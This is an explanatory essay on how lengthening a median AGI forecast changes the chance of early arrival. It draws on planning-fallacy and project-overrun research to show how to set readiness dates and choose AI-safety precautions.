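# How longer median AGI timelines affect the chance of early arrival and planning for AI safety

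## What an AGI forecast says and why some people lengthen it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI about as capable as people at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive. A full forecast gives a probability for each possible arrival date. Most readers see only one year from it, usually the median, the year by which the forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of having arrived.

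Some people think these medians are too early. Ordinary projects tend to finish later than planned, and if AGI forecasts share that optimism, they need extra time added. Suppose a forecaster accepts this and moves the median from four years away to six. A planner must then decide whether urgent work has become less urgent, such as whether a security upgrade can wait, and whether a five-year research programme is now worth starting. The change in the median is not enough information to decide this. The planner also needs to know how much probability remains on the next two or three years, and what kind of number the original four was.

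### The parts of a timeline distribution

A timeline distribution is the set of probabilities a forecaster gives to the possible arrival dates of AGI. One of the best documented belongs to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), reproduces the distribution Kokotajlo held in early 2026. It covers the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, calls this milestone Top-Expert-Dominating AI and treats it as AGI.

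The mode of the distribution, its single most likely year, was 2028. Kokotajlo nevertheless gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and more exactly December of that year according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. An interval of this kind leaves out the earliest tenth of the probability and the latest tenth, so even a range of more than twenty years had one chance in five of missing the date. (Kokotajlo has revised the numbers since.)

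Kokotajlo placed 23 percentage points of probability in the roughly two years between the peak and the median, or eleven to twelve points a year. The next 40 points are spread over the twenty or more years from the median to the far end of the interval, an average of at most two points a year. This probability, spread thinly over dates far later than the median, is called the right tail, and it is why the median comes after the peak.

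The lopsidedness arises because AGI can be late by any amount but can't arrive before today. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a version of this point in Habryka's *AI Timelines*, a 2023 written dialogue between three forecasters. She said that when the question is whether something will take four years or more than four, nearly any doubt about the technology pushes the answer towards "more". The AI Futures Project adds that it projects slower growth in computing power and the research workforce in later years, so a given amount of uncertainty about what AGI requires covers more calendar years at the late end.

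The three participants in the 2023 dialogue gave medians of 4 years away (Kokotajlo), 13 years away (Cotra) and 40 years away (Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch) for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Although these medians differ widely, Ord observes that the three distributions have the same shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlap a good deal.

Two medians are comparable only when they refer to the same event, and small differences in wording can shift the median by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median was 2047 for unaided machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. People also disagree about what counts as AGI. In February 2026 a piece in *Nature* argued that the leading systems of the day already qualified. Ord sets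 the bar higher and, for planning, prefers to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress.

### Why one year cannot stand in for the curve

In early 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI had a median about four years away, with a 10% chance of arrival within one year, a 10% chance that it would take more than twenty-five, and the remaining 80% in between. No single year conveys that spread. The peak is the only point that stands out on the curve, but Kokotajlo thought AGI was unlikely to arrive by then. The median is a better choice, but Ord expects almost anyone who hears "four years" to understand something like three to five.

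Ord also grouped the same probabilities by US presidential term. AGI has a 28% chance of arriving during the current term in this distribution, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% in later terms. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three. They would have no protection if AGI came early, and if it came late, they would have no work under way that takes a long time to produce results.

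Forecasts that name a single year also lead people to talk past each other. Someone who speaks of a transformed world within a few years may mean only that the chance is large enough to worry about. Someone who replies that ten or twenty years is more likely may also be right, and Ord holds both views. Naming a year also does damage if it passes without AGI, because the public tends to treat the forecast as failed even when the forecaster had put the chance below 50%.

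Newspapers had a related problem around the start of 2026, when several reported that the *AI 2027* forecast had moved later. According to the AI Futures Project, the *Washington Post* compared the group's old mode with Kokotajlo's new median, while the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old mode with the output of a new computer model, which by default used the settings of Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland. The group's forecasts really had moved later, but part of the reported delay was the gap between mode and median. In a distribution skewed towards later dates, the median comes after the mode even when nobody has changed their mind, and in Kokotajlo's the gap was two years.

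### The planning fallacy

The case for lengthening forecasts comes from psychology. In 1979 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for the belief that one's own project will go to plan, even when one knows that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured it on work that people cared about. They asked 37 psychology students in the final semester of an honours thesis course at the University of Waterloo to predict as accurately as possible when they would submit their theses. The students also gave a best-case date, which assumed that the work met no problems, and a worst-case date, which assumed that everything went wrong. The course coordinator recorded the day each thesis arrived.

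| Forecast | Average, in days from the call | Share of students who finished by it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average. This understates the time taken, because it leaves out four students who had still not finished two semesters after the call. Dividing the actual average by the forecast average gives an overrun ratio of about 1.64, meaning the theses took nearly two-thirds longer than the students expected.

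Some of the lateness in the table may not come from bias. Delays can be long but early finishes can't be very early, so a student who names the most likely day (the mode) will usually finish after it, even with sound judgement. Kokotajlo gives a 27% chance that AGI arrives by the mode of his forecast, close to the 29.7% of students who finished by their best estimate. The bottom row is harder to explain without bias, because students should nearly always finish by a date they set assuming everything would go wrong, and fewer than half did.

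Asking for pessimism did not make the students' forecasts more accurate, either. Their worst-case dates were less biased towards optimism than their best estimates, but missed by 23.2 days on average, compared with 22.6 for the best estimates. Students who predicted a longer wait did generally have one, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times. Because the forecasts ranked the students roughly correctly but were too short overall, lengthening them all would be a suitable correction.

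Buehler and colleagues attributed the error to planners' habit of imagining the steps of the task in front of them while paying little attention to how long such tasks have taken before. In a later experiment, the optimism disappeared when the researchers told participants to connect relevant past experience with their prediction. Outside observers overestimated how long other people would take, a bias that could also affect people who correct others' forecasts. *Backward planning*, a study of a possible remedy, reviews later research that found the basic underestimation in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

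### Correcting a schedule once, and correcting it twice

A schedule correction adjusts a forecast for the tendency of plans to run late. *Planning for the planning fallacy* traces the standard method to Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. The forecaster first sets aside the details of the project, then works out the distribution of results among similar projects and compares the project with it. Bent Flyvbjerg applied a simpler version to a large sample of projects, comparing predicted costs with actual ones. For time, the simplest version is a multiplier. If comparable projects took one and a half times as long as planned, a four-year plan becomes a six-year forecast.

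Forecasters disagree about whether AI progress resembles a project schedule. In the 2023 dialogue, Erdil thought Kokotajlo had left too little room for things to go wrong. Kokotajlo replied that correcting for the planning fallacy makes no sense when extrapolating a trend.

Even someone who accepts the comparison should apply the multiplier only to a step-by-step plan that contains no allowance for delay. In an example from one reply to Ord's essay, a person's best estimate for a project is six months, but when asked to write the project out step by step, the same person arrives at four. The two extra months are a buffer for delays, some foreseeable and some not. A colleague who wants to check the reasoning can follow the four-month version more easily, but anyone whose own work depends on the result should plan on six.

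Applying the multiplier of one and a half to the four-month plan gives six months, which matches the best estimate, but applying it to the six-month estimate gives nine months and counts the delay twice. It is easy to make the same mistake with AGI. If the four years in the opening example were the length of a smooth scenario, then six is a reasonable median. If they were a median that already allowed for setbacks, the planning fallacy alone is no reason to change it, and the forecaster needs some other argument for the extra two years.

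The example in the reply was meant to explain why *AI 2027* is set earlier than its authors expected AGI. According to the AI Futures Project, two of them had later medians for AGI when the step-by-step scenario came out: 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. However, Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began in January 2024.

Published forecasts often allow for delay. In Habryka's dialogue, Kokotajlo conceded that he had fallen for the planning fallacy about how quickly AI companies would act on what was technically possible, and he thought this pushed things back by a few years. In *Self driving car bets*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that seeing things take surprisingly long had tempered his forecast for transformative AI, but he still put the chance of its arrival by July 2033 at 30% or more.

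Lifland's adjustment is the easiest to see because Lifland published the forecast before and after making it. The forecast was for the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's model, run with Lifland's settings, gave a median of late 2030. Lifland moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. The adjusted forecast gave a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. An earlier model had put a similar milestone in December 2028. Lifland had chosen 2030 instead, and had come to think that date looked more accurate. Adding a further margin to the 2032 figure for the same unknown mistakes would count them twice.

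A forecast that already allows for delay can still allow too little. The students' worst-case predictions in effect allowed for delay, and the average thesis still took longer, though the difference was too small to be statistically significant. Matching the actual times would have required multiplying the worst-case predictions by about 1.14, far less than the 1.64 required for the best estimates. So a median AGI forecast that already includes some delay may need to be lengthened further, but only by the delay the forecaster missed. Nobody can measure that for AGI, because there are no finished cases to compare with the forecasts.

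Doubt about a forecast does not always justify a later median. When Kokotajlo looked at the output of the same model in December 2025, caution was a reason to move the dates later. Some private information and an intuition that full automation of coding could not be more than five years away were reasons to move them earlier. The benchmark evidence was limited enough to mislead in either direction, since nobody knew how the trend would continue or what level of performance full automation would require. Kokotajlo left the median unchanged and widened the distribution on both sides, putting more probability on a wait of decades and on the very near future, including a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026.

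## What a longer median does to the chance of early arrival

Kokotajlo raised the chance of early arrival without moving the median. A median can also move years later without changing the chance of arrival in the next two years. How much that chance changes depends on how the forecaster adds the delay. In the example below, five ways of moving a median from four years to six leave the two-year chance at 0%, 8%, 14%, 15% and 19%.

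### A forecast to experiment on

The example, which isn't anyone's real forecast, is a lognormal distribution with a median of four years and a log-spread of 0.8.

A lognormal distribution is symmetrical in ratios, so AGI is as likely to arrive in half the median time or less as it is to take twice the median time or more. An ordinary bell curve is symmetrical in differences, such as at least two years before or after the median date. Bernhardsson (2022), in *σ-driven project management*, applies the symmetry in ratios to software, where a job estimated at one month will sometimes take half a month and sometimes two.

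The log-spread measures how large those ratios typically are. (Formally, it is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the arrival time.) At 0.8, about two-thirds of the probability lies within a factor of 2.2 of the median, which here means between 1.8 and 8.9 years from now. The chance of arrival within t years is

F(t) = Φ( ln(t/4) / 0.8 )

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For two years, ln(2/4) is −0.69, dividing by 0.8 gives −0.87, and 19% of the bell curve lies below that point. The same formula gives 69% for six years.

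Like the published forecasts, this one is lopsided, with a peak just after two years and a mean of 5.5 years. It is narrower than Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, with a 90th percentile of eleven years rather than more than twenty-five.

### Five corrections that all give six years

Each correction in the table moves the median from four years to six.

| Correction | Chance of arrival within two years | Result |
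|---|---|---|
| None | F(2) = Φ( ln(2/4) / 0.8 ) | 19% |
| Add two years to every date | F(2 − 2) = F(0) | 0% |
| Multiply every duration by 1.5 | F(2/1.5) = Φ( ln(2/6) / 0.8 ) | 8% |
| Multiply by an independent, uncertain overrun ratio with median 1.5 and log-spread 0.7 | Φ( ln(2/6) / √(0.8² + 0.7²) ) | 15% |
| Give 28% weight to a slow world with no arrival within six years | 0.72 × F(2) | 14% |
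| Move probability only from years two to six into later years | F(2) | 19% |

Adding two years to every possible arrival date would be right if all AI progress stopped today for exactly two years and then resumed at its old pace. AGI couldn't arrive during the halt. Ordinary delays don't work like this, since a project one month from completion rarely needs another two years. The chance of AGI within two years is also 0% only if the halt is certain. A forecaster who gives the halt an 80% chance, and keeps the old forecast if there is no halt, would still give AGI a 4% chance of arriving within two years.

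Multiplying every duration by 1.5 makes sense for someone who believes the work will go at two-thirds of the speed the forecaster assumed, whatever route it takes. This is the usual correction for the planning fallacy. The 19% chance of arrival within two years becomes a 19% chance within three years, and the chance within two years falls to 8%. The remaining chance depends on how wide the original forecast was. With an original log-spread of 1.1, which is closer to Kokotajlo's, the two-year chance would fall from 26% to 16%. With a log-spread of 0.5, it would fall from 8% to 1%.

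The uncertain overrun ratio suits a forecaster who thinks events typically take half as long again as forecasts like this one predict, but doesn't know how far off this one is. Multiplying two independent lognormal quantities multiplies their medians and adds the squares of their log-spreads, so the corrected forecast has a median of six years and a log-spread of 1.06. The later median lowers the chance of arrival within two years, and the wider spread raises it part of the way back, to 15%. If the log-spread of the overrun ratio were about 0.98, the two effects would cancel and the chance would stay at 19%. With any more uncertainty, the correction would make arrival within two years more likely than before, even though the median would be two years later.

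About 11 of those 15 percentage points come from cases where the overrun ratio is below one, meaning that AGI arrives sooner than originally forecast. A ratio with a median of 1.5 and a log-spread of 0.7 has a 28% chance of being below one. (A similar share of the thesis students finished by their best estimate, so the figure isn't unreasonable.) If the forecaster accepts that AGI may run late but not early, and so treats every ratio below one as exactly one, the two-year chance drops to about 10%. Anyone who uses this correction to argue that the early risk survives a longer median has to believe that the original forecast could have put AGI too late.

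The slow world suits a forecaster who doubts that current methods can reach AGI at all. The forecaster keeps the original dates if those methods work, and otherwise assumes that AGI needs a new discovery that will take more than six years. For the median to land on six years, the weight w on the slow world must satisfy (1 − w) × 0.69 = 0.5, which gives 28%. The chance of arrival by any date within those six years then shrinks by 28%, so the two-year chance falls from 19% to 14%. A planner who hears that a forecaster has become more sceptical about the current approach should expect this sort of change, in which the early risk falls by about a quarter while the median lengthens by a much larger proportion.

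Taking probability only out of years two to six fits delays that haven't started yet. The AI Futures Project says limits on chip production, investment, recruitment and energy could slow the growth of AI's inputs. If such limits took hold two years from now and halved the pace of everything after that, arrival in year four would move to year six, and no date before year two would change. The forecaster would have a median of six years and the same 19% chance of arrival within two. This is probably the least familiar of the five beliefs, because people tend to picture delays as affecting a project from the beginning.

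### What a median leaves open

For the median to reach six years, the chance of arrival within six years has to fall from 69% to 50%. So 19 percentage points have to move from before year six to after it, and they can come from anywhere in those six years. The first two years hold 19 points and the next four hold 50, so the points that move could come almost entirely from the first two years or entirely from the next four.

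Someone who hears only the new median knows even less, because they don't have the original curve. A median of six years is compatible with any two-year chance from zero to just under 50%. For example, a forecaster who thinks one more round of scaling will either produce AGI or show that the approach is a dead end might put 49% on the next two years, 1% on the four years after that and 50% on everything later. Another forecaster with the same six-year median might consider arrival within two years impossible. A second number, such as the two-year chance, would distinguish the two forecasts.

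Stretching the right tail of a forecast changes neither the median nor the chance of early arrival. Many people correct a forecast this way because they think of things that run late as able to run very late. In the example, suppose each date after year four moves twice as far past year four, so that year six becomes year eight and year ten becomes year sixteen. The mean rises from 5.5 years to 7.8. The median stays at four, because half of the probability still lies before it, and the chance of arrival within two years stays at 19%. To move the median past year four, the forecaster has to move some probability from before year four to after it.

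The mean and median can differ widely in real projects. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared actual with estimated costs for 4,677 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014. The mean ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8, and the median was 1.0. The typical project came in on budget, but a small number of very large overruns raised the mean, including a customisation job that was budgeted at $1,500 and cost $425,000. Multiplying a median forecast by 1.8 would therefore be a mistake, because 1.8 is a correction for the mean.

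Bernhardsson (2019), in *Why software projects take longer than you think*, similarly suspects that programmers are decent at judging the median time for a task and bad at judging the average. If a task is equally likely to take half a week, one week or two weeks, an estimate of one week matches the median, but the average is nearly 1.2 weeks. The average matters to a manager adding up many tasks. But AGI arrives only once, and a forecaster whose median is already right has no reason to move it just because the average is higher.

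Widening a forecast on both sides has a different effect from stretching its tail. If the log-spread in the example rises from 0.8 to 1.2 and the median stays at four years, the chance of arrival within two years rises from 19% to 28%, and the 90th percentile moves from eleven years to more than eighteen. A forecaster who responds to criticism by becoming less sure in both directions therefore assigns a higher probability to early arrival.

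### How much real overruns vary

Project cost records contradict the assumption behind a fixed multiplier, that every project runs late in the same proportion. Of the 4,677 projects counted in *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023), 1,870 (40%) went over budget and 495 (about 11%) cost more than twice the estimate.

Costs aren't dates, however, and schedules seem to vary less. For 962 of the projects, Flyvbjerg and colleagues also had planned and actual durations. They found that a power law, a curve on which very large values are rare but much less rare than on a bell curve, fitted the ratios above 1.08. On their fitted curve, the share of these late projects with an overrun ratio greater than x is

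(x / 1.08)^−2.3

so half of them took more than about 1.46 times as long as planned, 24% took more than twice as long, and about one in ten took more than three times as long. For costs, the tail is fatter.

Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2012), in *Overspend?*, found a similar contrast in 1,355 public-sector IT projects that lasted nearly three years on average. The typical project had no cost overrun and took 24% longer than expected. Among the 18% of projects with the worst cost overruns, the median cost overrun was 130%, but the median schedule overrun was 41%. Extreme cost overruns would therefore be a poor guide to how uncertain an overrun ratio for AGI should be.

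Other data on durations still show wide variation. In *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, Little (2006) found that the ratios of actual to estimated duration for software projects at Landmark Graphics followed a lognormal distribution. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, the 106 projects in that sample took twice as long as planned on average, and the worst overrun was close to 700%.

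So a fixed multiplier does not describe projects realistically, but it may still be a fair approximation for the early years of an AGI forecast. Multiplying the four-year forecast by overrun ratios drawn from the fitted curve for late projects gives a median of 6.5 years and about a 9% chance of arrival within two years. A fixed multiplier with the same median would give 7%. The long tail of very large overruns, the best-known finding of this research, hardly changes the chance of early arrival, because a project that takes five times as long as planned would not be early anyway.

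The chance of early arrival depends on how often projects finish ahead of their estimates, and by how much. The fitted curve starts at 1.08, so it leaves those projects out. Cost data are the nearest substitute, and they differ greatly by type of project. Most IT projects stayed within budget. But *When IT projects go wild*, Percival's summary of research comparing project types, reports that every Olympic Games in the research went over budget, as did 97% of nuclear power projects. Someone who thinks building AGI resembles building a nuclear power station should use something close to a fixed multiplier and accept a large fall in the chance of early arrival. Someone who thinks it resembles an IT project can keep more of the early probability, but has less reason to move the median.

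Both the large IT sample and the Landmark data also leave out cancelled projects. Flyvbjerg and colleagues add that the 29 firms that agreed to share their records, out of 367 approached, probably manage projects better than most. The true record is therefore likely to be worse than the published one. A cancelled project has no overrun ratio, so a bigger multiplier doesn't represent it well. Giving some weight to a slow world represents cancellation better, because it allows for the possibility that the current attempt fails and a different one has to succeed later.

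### When project data count the same doubt twice

Using any of these figures to choose the log-spread of the uncertain overrun ratio would count some uncertainty twice. A project's overrun ratio compares its actual duration with a single planned duration, so the spread across projects includes the ordinary ways a project can go well or badly. The illustrative forecast already includes those, because it is a distribution with a log-spread of 0.8 rather than a plan for exactly four years.

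If the forecast had been a plan for exactly four years, multiplying it by the same uncertain ratio would give a log-spread of 0.7 and a 6% chance of arrival within two years. Applying the ratio to a forecast that already has a log-spread of 0.8 raises that chance to 15%. Much of the difference may come from counting the same uncertainty twice. This mistake is like correcting a median that has already been corrected, but it widens the forecast and so overstates the chance of early arrival.

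Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe the estimates in the IT records as typically "most likely" cases with an allowance of at most 15% for contingencies. Such estimates correspond more to the peak of a forecast than to its median, so applying a ratio taken from them to a median would also lengthen it by too much.

The log-spread of 0.7 makes sense only as doubt about the forecast as a whole, such as the chance that everyone who produced it shared a mistaken assumption. Project records can't measure that. It would be better to compare earlier AI forecasts with what happened afterwards, and there is a little evidence of this kind. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), events were moving about 70–90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. If that pace lasted, the overrun ratio would be between about 1.1 and 1.4, a narrow range that favours a nearly fixed multiplier. But this evidence covers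 little more than a year of one scenario, and forecasters who expect progress to slow down or speed up later don't assume a constant pace.

### Whether longer waits overrun by more

The 15% also depends on independence. The calculation assumes that the overrun ratio has nothing to do with how soon AGI would have arrived on the original forecast. If the two are related, with a correlation ρ between their logarithms, the log-spread of the corrected forecast becomes

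√(0.8² + 0.7² + 2 × ρ × 0.8 × 0.7)

When the correlation ρ is positive, later dates are delayed proportionally more than early ones. The two-year chance is 18% at a ρ of 0.3 and returns to the original 19% at about 0.43. When ρ is negative, early dates are delayed proportionally more, and at −0.3 the chance is 11%.

The evidence from projects is mixed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant difference in cost overruns between short, medium and long projects (p = 0.933), which supports independence. In the earlier public-sector sample, Budzier and Flyvbjerg found that each additional year of duration added 4.2 percentage points to the average cost risk, and that long projects were more likely to go disastrously over budget. This suggests a modest positive correlation, with a six-year project having about 17 points more cost risk than a two-year project. Neither result concerns delays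 directly.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest a mechanism that could also produce a positive correlation. They simulated an IT system with 300 components, about half of them with no links to the others and one with links to 75. In each of 5,000 runs, a random component went over budget, and the overrun spread to every component connected to it. The totals followed a power law much like the one for real overruns, although the researchers didn't test the mechanism on actual projects. If progress towards AGI has parts linked in this way, a delay has more ways to spread when many parts are unfinished than when almost all are in place.

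Another argument for a positive correlation is weaker than it looks. *Multiple estimates for the same project* (2021), an analysis of 882 successive estimates for 121 Landmark projects, points out that an estimate can't be smaller than the work already done. When a project is half finished, its final total can therefore be at most twice the current estimate, and when it is 90% finished, at most 1.11 times. But this limit applies to the total, counted from the beginning of the project, while an AGI forecast counts only the time that remains. The last tenth of a project can take three or ten times as long as expected, so a forecast can be far off even when AGI is close.

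There is also good reason to expect a negative correlation. The earliest dates in a forecast may be early because the forecaster left steps out of those scenarios, in which case they need the most correction. Comparisons between different projects can't settle this, because the assumption is about different possible futures of a single project. A forecaster who uses an uncertain overrun ratio would do better to quote a range, from about 11% to 18% in this example, than 15% alone.

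### Later forecasts that are also less certain

In practice, a forecast that moves later often widens too. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce the uncertainty about when the Automated Coder would arrive. The group replied that it should on average, but that if arrival appears further away, they might become less confident, because the uncertainty gets "smeared out over more years in the right tail".

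That kind of widening doesn't necessarily preserve the early probability. Multiplying every duration in the example by 1.5 widens the 80% interval from about ten years to about fifteen, but the log-spread stays at 0.8 and the two-year chance falls to 8%. To keep the early chance from falling, the uncertainty also has to grow on the near side of the median. With a median of six years, the log-spread would have to be about 1.27 for the two-year chance to stay at 19%.

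Lifland's correction to the Automated Coder forecast made it both later and wider. The median moved roughly a third further away, to six and a half years, while the date by which arrival had a 90% chance, originally 2062, moved nearly two-thirds further away. A fixed multiplier would have moved both by the same proportion. The corrected forecast also gives a 10% chance of arrival within about eighteen months. In the illustrative forecast after multiplication by 1.5, the chance doesn't reach 10% until just over two years from now, even though its median is half a year earlier than Lifland's.

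A later median can even come with a higher chance of early arrival. A commenter on Ord's essay, which the research group Forethought published, reported this after giving weight to other people's forecasts as well as their own. Their distribution became a bit wider and its median moved later, but their probability for very short timelines went up. In the example, moving the median from four years to six while widening the log-spread to 1.5 raises the chance of arrival within two years from 19% to 23%.

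## How to tell which part of a forecast a decision depends on

In the running example, the uncertain overrun ratio moves the median from four years to six and lowers the chance of arrival within two years from 19% to 15%. Which change a planner should care about depends on the decision, and mainly on how bad it would be to expect AGI too early or too late.

*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the best single number to pick from a distribution depends on how bad each kind of error is. If the harm grows in proportion to the error and is the same in both directions, the median is best. If errors in one direction are worse, the best number is some other percentile. The mode is best only when the number must be almost exactly right and a near miss is as bad as a distant one.

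Gneiting also simulated a volatile asset price to show what happens when people ignore this. One forecaster knew the process behind the price and forecast its mean every day, while another always forecast 0.05. The second had a slightly smaller average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), because forecasting the median minimizes that error, and the price's lopsided distribution had a mean well above its median.

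### Choosing a readiness date

Suppose a planner must now choose a readiness date d, by which a safeguard will be in place. Let a be the loss for each year the safeguard is ready before AGI arrives, from upkeep or from staff who could have done other work. Let b be the loss for each year AGI exists without the safeguard.

At any time t, the planner can compare having the safeguard with not having it. Having it wastes money at the rate a if AGI hasn't arrived, which has probability 1 − F(t). Not having it does damage at the rate b if AGI has arrived, which has probability F(t). The safeguard should be in place once b × F(t) is larger than a × (1 − F(t)), so the best date satisfies

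F(d) = a / (a + b)

Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs (2015), in *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value*, derive the same result for people who use weather forecasts to decide how much protection to buy. They also treat choosing an amount as a series of yes-or-no choices, one for each extra unit. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, give a version for betting. A person who is offered a bet that an outcome will exceed a threshold should accept only if a particular percentile of their forecast is above that threshold. The stakes determine which percentile, and the rest of the forecast doesn't affect the decision.

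| Cost of a year late, compared with a year early | Percentile that sets the date | Original forecast | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50th | 4.00 years | 6.00 years |
| 3 times as much | 25th | 2.33 years | 2.93 years |
| 9 times as much | 10th | 1.43 years | 1.54 years |
| 99 times as much | 1st | 0.62 years | 0.51 years |

If being ready too late is as bad as being ready too early, the correction moves the readiness date later by the full two years. If being late is nine times as bad, the date moves later by about five weeks. If being late is more than about fifteen times as bad, the correction moves the date earlier, because the wider spread then outweighs the later median.

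The five-week delay depends on the type of correction. If the forecaster had multiplied every duration by 1.5, the 10th percentile would have moved from 1.43 to 2.15 years, a delay of more than eight months.

*AI Risk timelines* (2026), a forum post, proposes that the deadline for a global treaty banning superintelligent AI should be the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, rather than the median. The formula supports an early deadline when being late is very harmful, but it gives exactly 10% only when being late is nine times as harmful as being early. The post justifies the early deadline by the risk of human extinction, which would call for a much lower percentile. One commenter objected that the forecasts behind the post define AGI by tests such as exam mathematics and a video game, which an AI could pass without being dangerous. If so, the planner has set the deadline using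 the harm from a dangerous AI but the forecast date for an AI that passes those tests.

### When being unready is a single catastrophe

Extinction also doesn't fit the assumption that harm builds up year by year. Suppose instead that being unready when AGI arrives causes a fixed loss L, however long the safeguard would still have taken. The expected cost of choosing the date d is then

L × F(d) + a × (the average number of years the safeguard spends waiting for AGI)

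If the planner delays the date slightly, the first term grows at the rate L × f(d), where f(d) is the height of the probability curve at d. The second term shrinks at the rate a × (1 − F(d)), because the delay saves upkeep only if AGI hasn't already arrived. These balance when

f(d) / (1 − F(d)) = a / L

The left-hand side is the hazard rate, the chance of arrival per year given that AGI hasn't arrived yet. The planner should be ready when this rate rises to a/L. Waiting another year saves a year's upkeep but risks the loss L if AGI arrives that year, so waiting makes sense only while the saving is larger than the expected loss.

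The median doesn't affect this choice because delaying the safeguard changes the loss only if AGI arrives during the delay. If AGI arrives before the delay begins, the catastrophe has already happened. If it arrives after the delay ends, the safeguard will be in place, so the choice is the same whether the remaining probability is spread over the next five years or the next fifty.

If the loss equals twenty years of upkeep, the planner should have the safeguard ready when the hazard rate reaches 5%. That happens after about seven months in the original forecast and about six in the corrected one, so the planner should be ready slightly earlier under the corrected forecast, even though its median is longer. If the loss equals only five years of upkeep, the threshold is 20%. The hazard rate reaches that level after 1.8 years in the original forecast, but in the corrected one it peaks at just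 under 14%, about three years from now, so under the corrected forecast the safeguard is never worth having.

Engineers solve a similar problem when they decide how long to run a machine before replacing it. *Reliability and Preventive Maintenance for Multivariate Gamma Degradation with Shared Random Effects* (2026) shows that there is a single best replacement time if the hazard rate keeps rising without limit. That condition is reasonable for something that wears out, but in AGI forecasts shaped like this one, the hazard rate rises, peaks and then falls, since several decades without AGI would suggest that something fundamental is missing. In the corrected forecast, the hazard rate drops below 5% again after about 42 years. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the planner should let the safeguard lapse.

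### Projects that take years to pay off

Some work is useful only if it finishes before AGI arrives. If a project has a lead time of ℓ years, would be worth V if it finished in time and would otherwise be worth nothing, its expected value is

V × (1 − F(ℓ))

For a five-year project, the correction raises the chance of finishing in time from 39% to 57%. For a ten-year project it rises from 13% to 32%, which makes the project about two and a half times as valuable. A one-year project has a chance of about 95% either way. (Ord uses the same calculation in the Forethought essay to decide whether a book is still worth writing.)

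A planner usually has to choose between projects, so their relative value matters more than their absolute value. Under the original forecast, a five-year project has to be worth about 2.5 times as much as a one-year project to be the better choice. Under the corrected forecast, 1.7 times is enough. A five-year research programme worth twice as much as a one-year project would therefore be the better choice only under the corrected forecast.

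The type of correction matters little here, because all three set the median at six years and five years is close to that. Multiplying every duration by 1.5 gives the five-year project a 59% chance, and putting some weight on a slow world gives it 56%. The median alone is therefore enough for deciding whether to start such a project, but not for choosing an early readiness date.

The formula assumes that all of a research programme's value arrives at the end. If the programme produces some useful results earlier, such as in its second year, the planner should multiply the value of each result by the chance that AGI hasn't arrived when it appears, then add up the products. Early results make the programme less dependent on the median than its official length suggests.

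### Yes-or-no precautions

Many precautions have no date to choose. The planner either takes them or doesn't, and they cover a fixed period, such as the next two years. A precaution is worth taking if

chance of arrival in the period × loss averted > cost

or, dividing both sides by the loss averted, if the chance is higher than the ratio of cost to loss. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, uses this ratio to judge how valuable forecasts are to different users. It points out that preparing for extreme weather is often worthwhile even when the probability is small.

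If the chance of AGI within two years falls from 19% to 15%, the only precautions that stop being worth taking are those that cost between 15% and 19% of the loss they would avert. Multiplying every duration by 1.5 would lower the chance to 8% and rule out more precautions, but those that cost less than 8% of the loss would still be worth taking.

When the potential loss is very large, the threshold can be much lower than any of these figures. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting within a year and carries on as though it won't. *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support* calculates thresholds of about 0.3% to 2% for evacuating people near New Zealand's Auckland Volcanic Field. A mayor using thresholds like these would act on a 15% chance as readily as on a 20% chance. In practice, a few individuals usually make this decision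 subjectively, with little quantitative support, according to Marzocchi and Woo (2007) in *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation*.

### Why project managers look at late dates

Project managers also plan around percentiles, but they choose late ones. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) used 200 past nuclear projects to estimate how much time to add to a new project's schedule. Adding 40% gives an even chance of finishing by the new date, and adding 104% gives an 80% chance. Decision-makers typically want an 80% chance for big one-off projects, and they asked for 95% for the British railway High Speed 2.

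Some governments have similar requirements for cost estimates. The Australian Department of Finance's *Defining P50 and P80* requires an estimate with 50% confidence when a project first seeks approval and one with 80% confidence at the second stage. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Guidance Note 3B* requires estimates at both 50% and 90% confidence.

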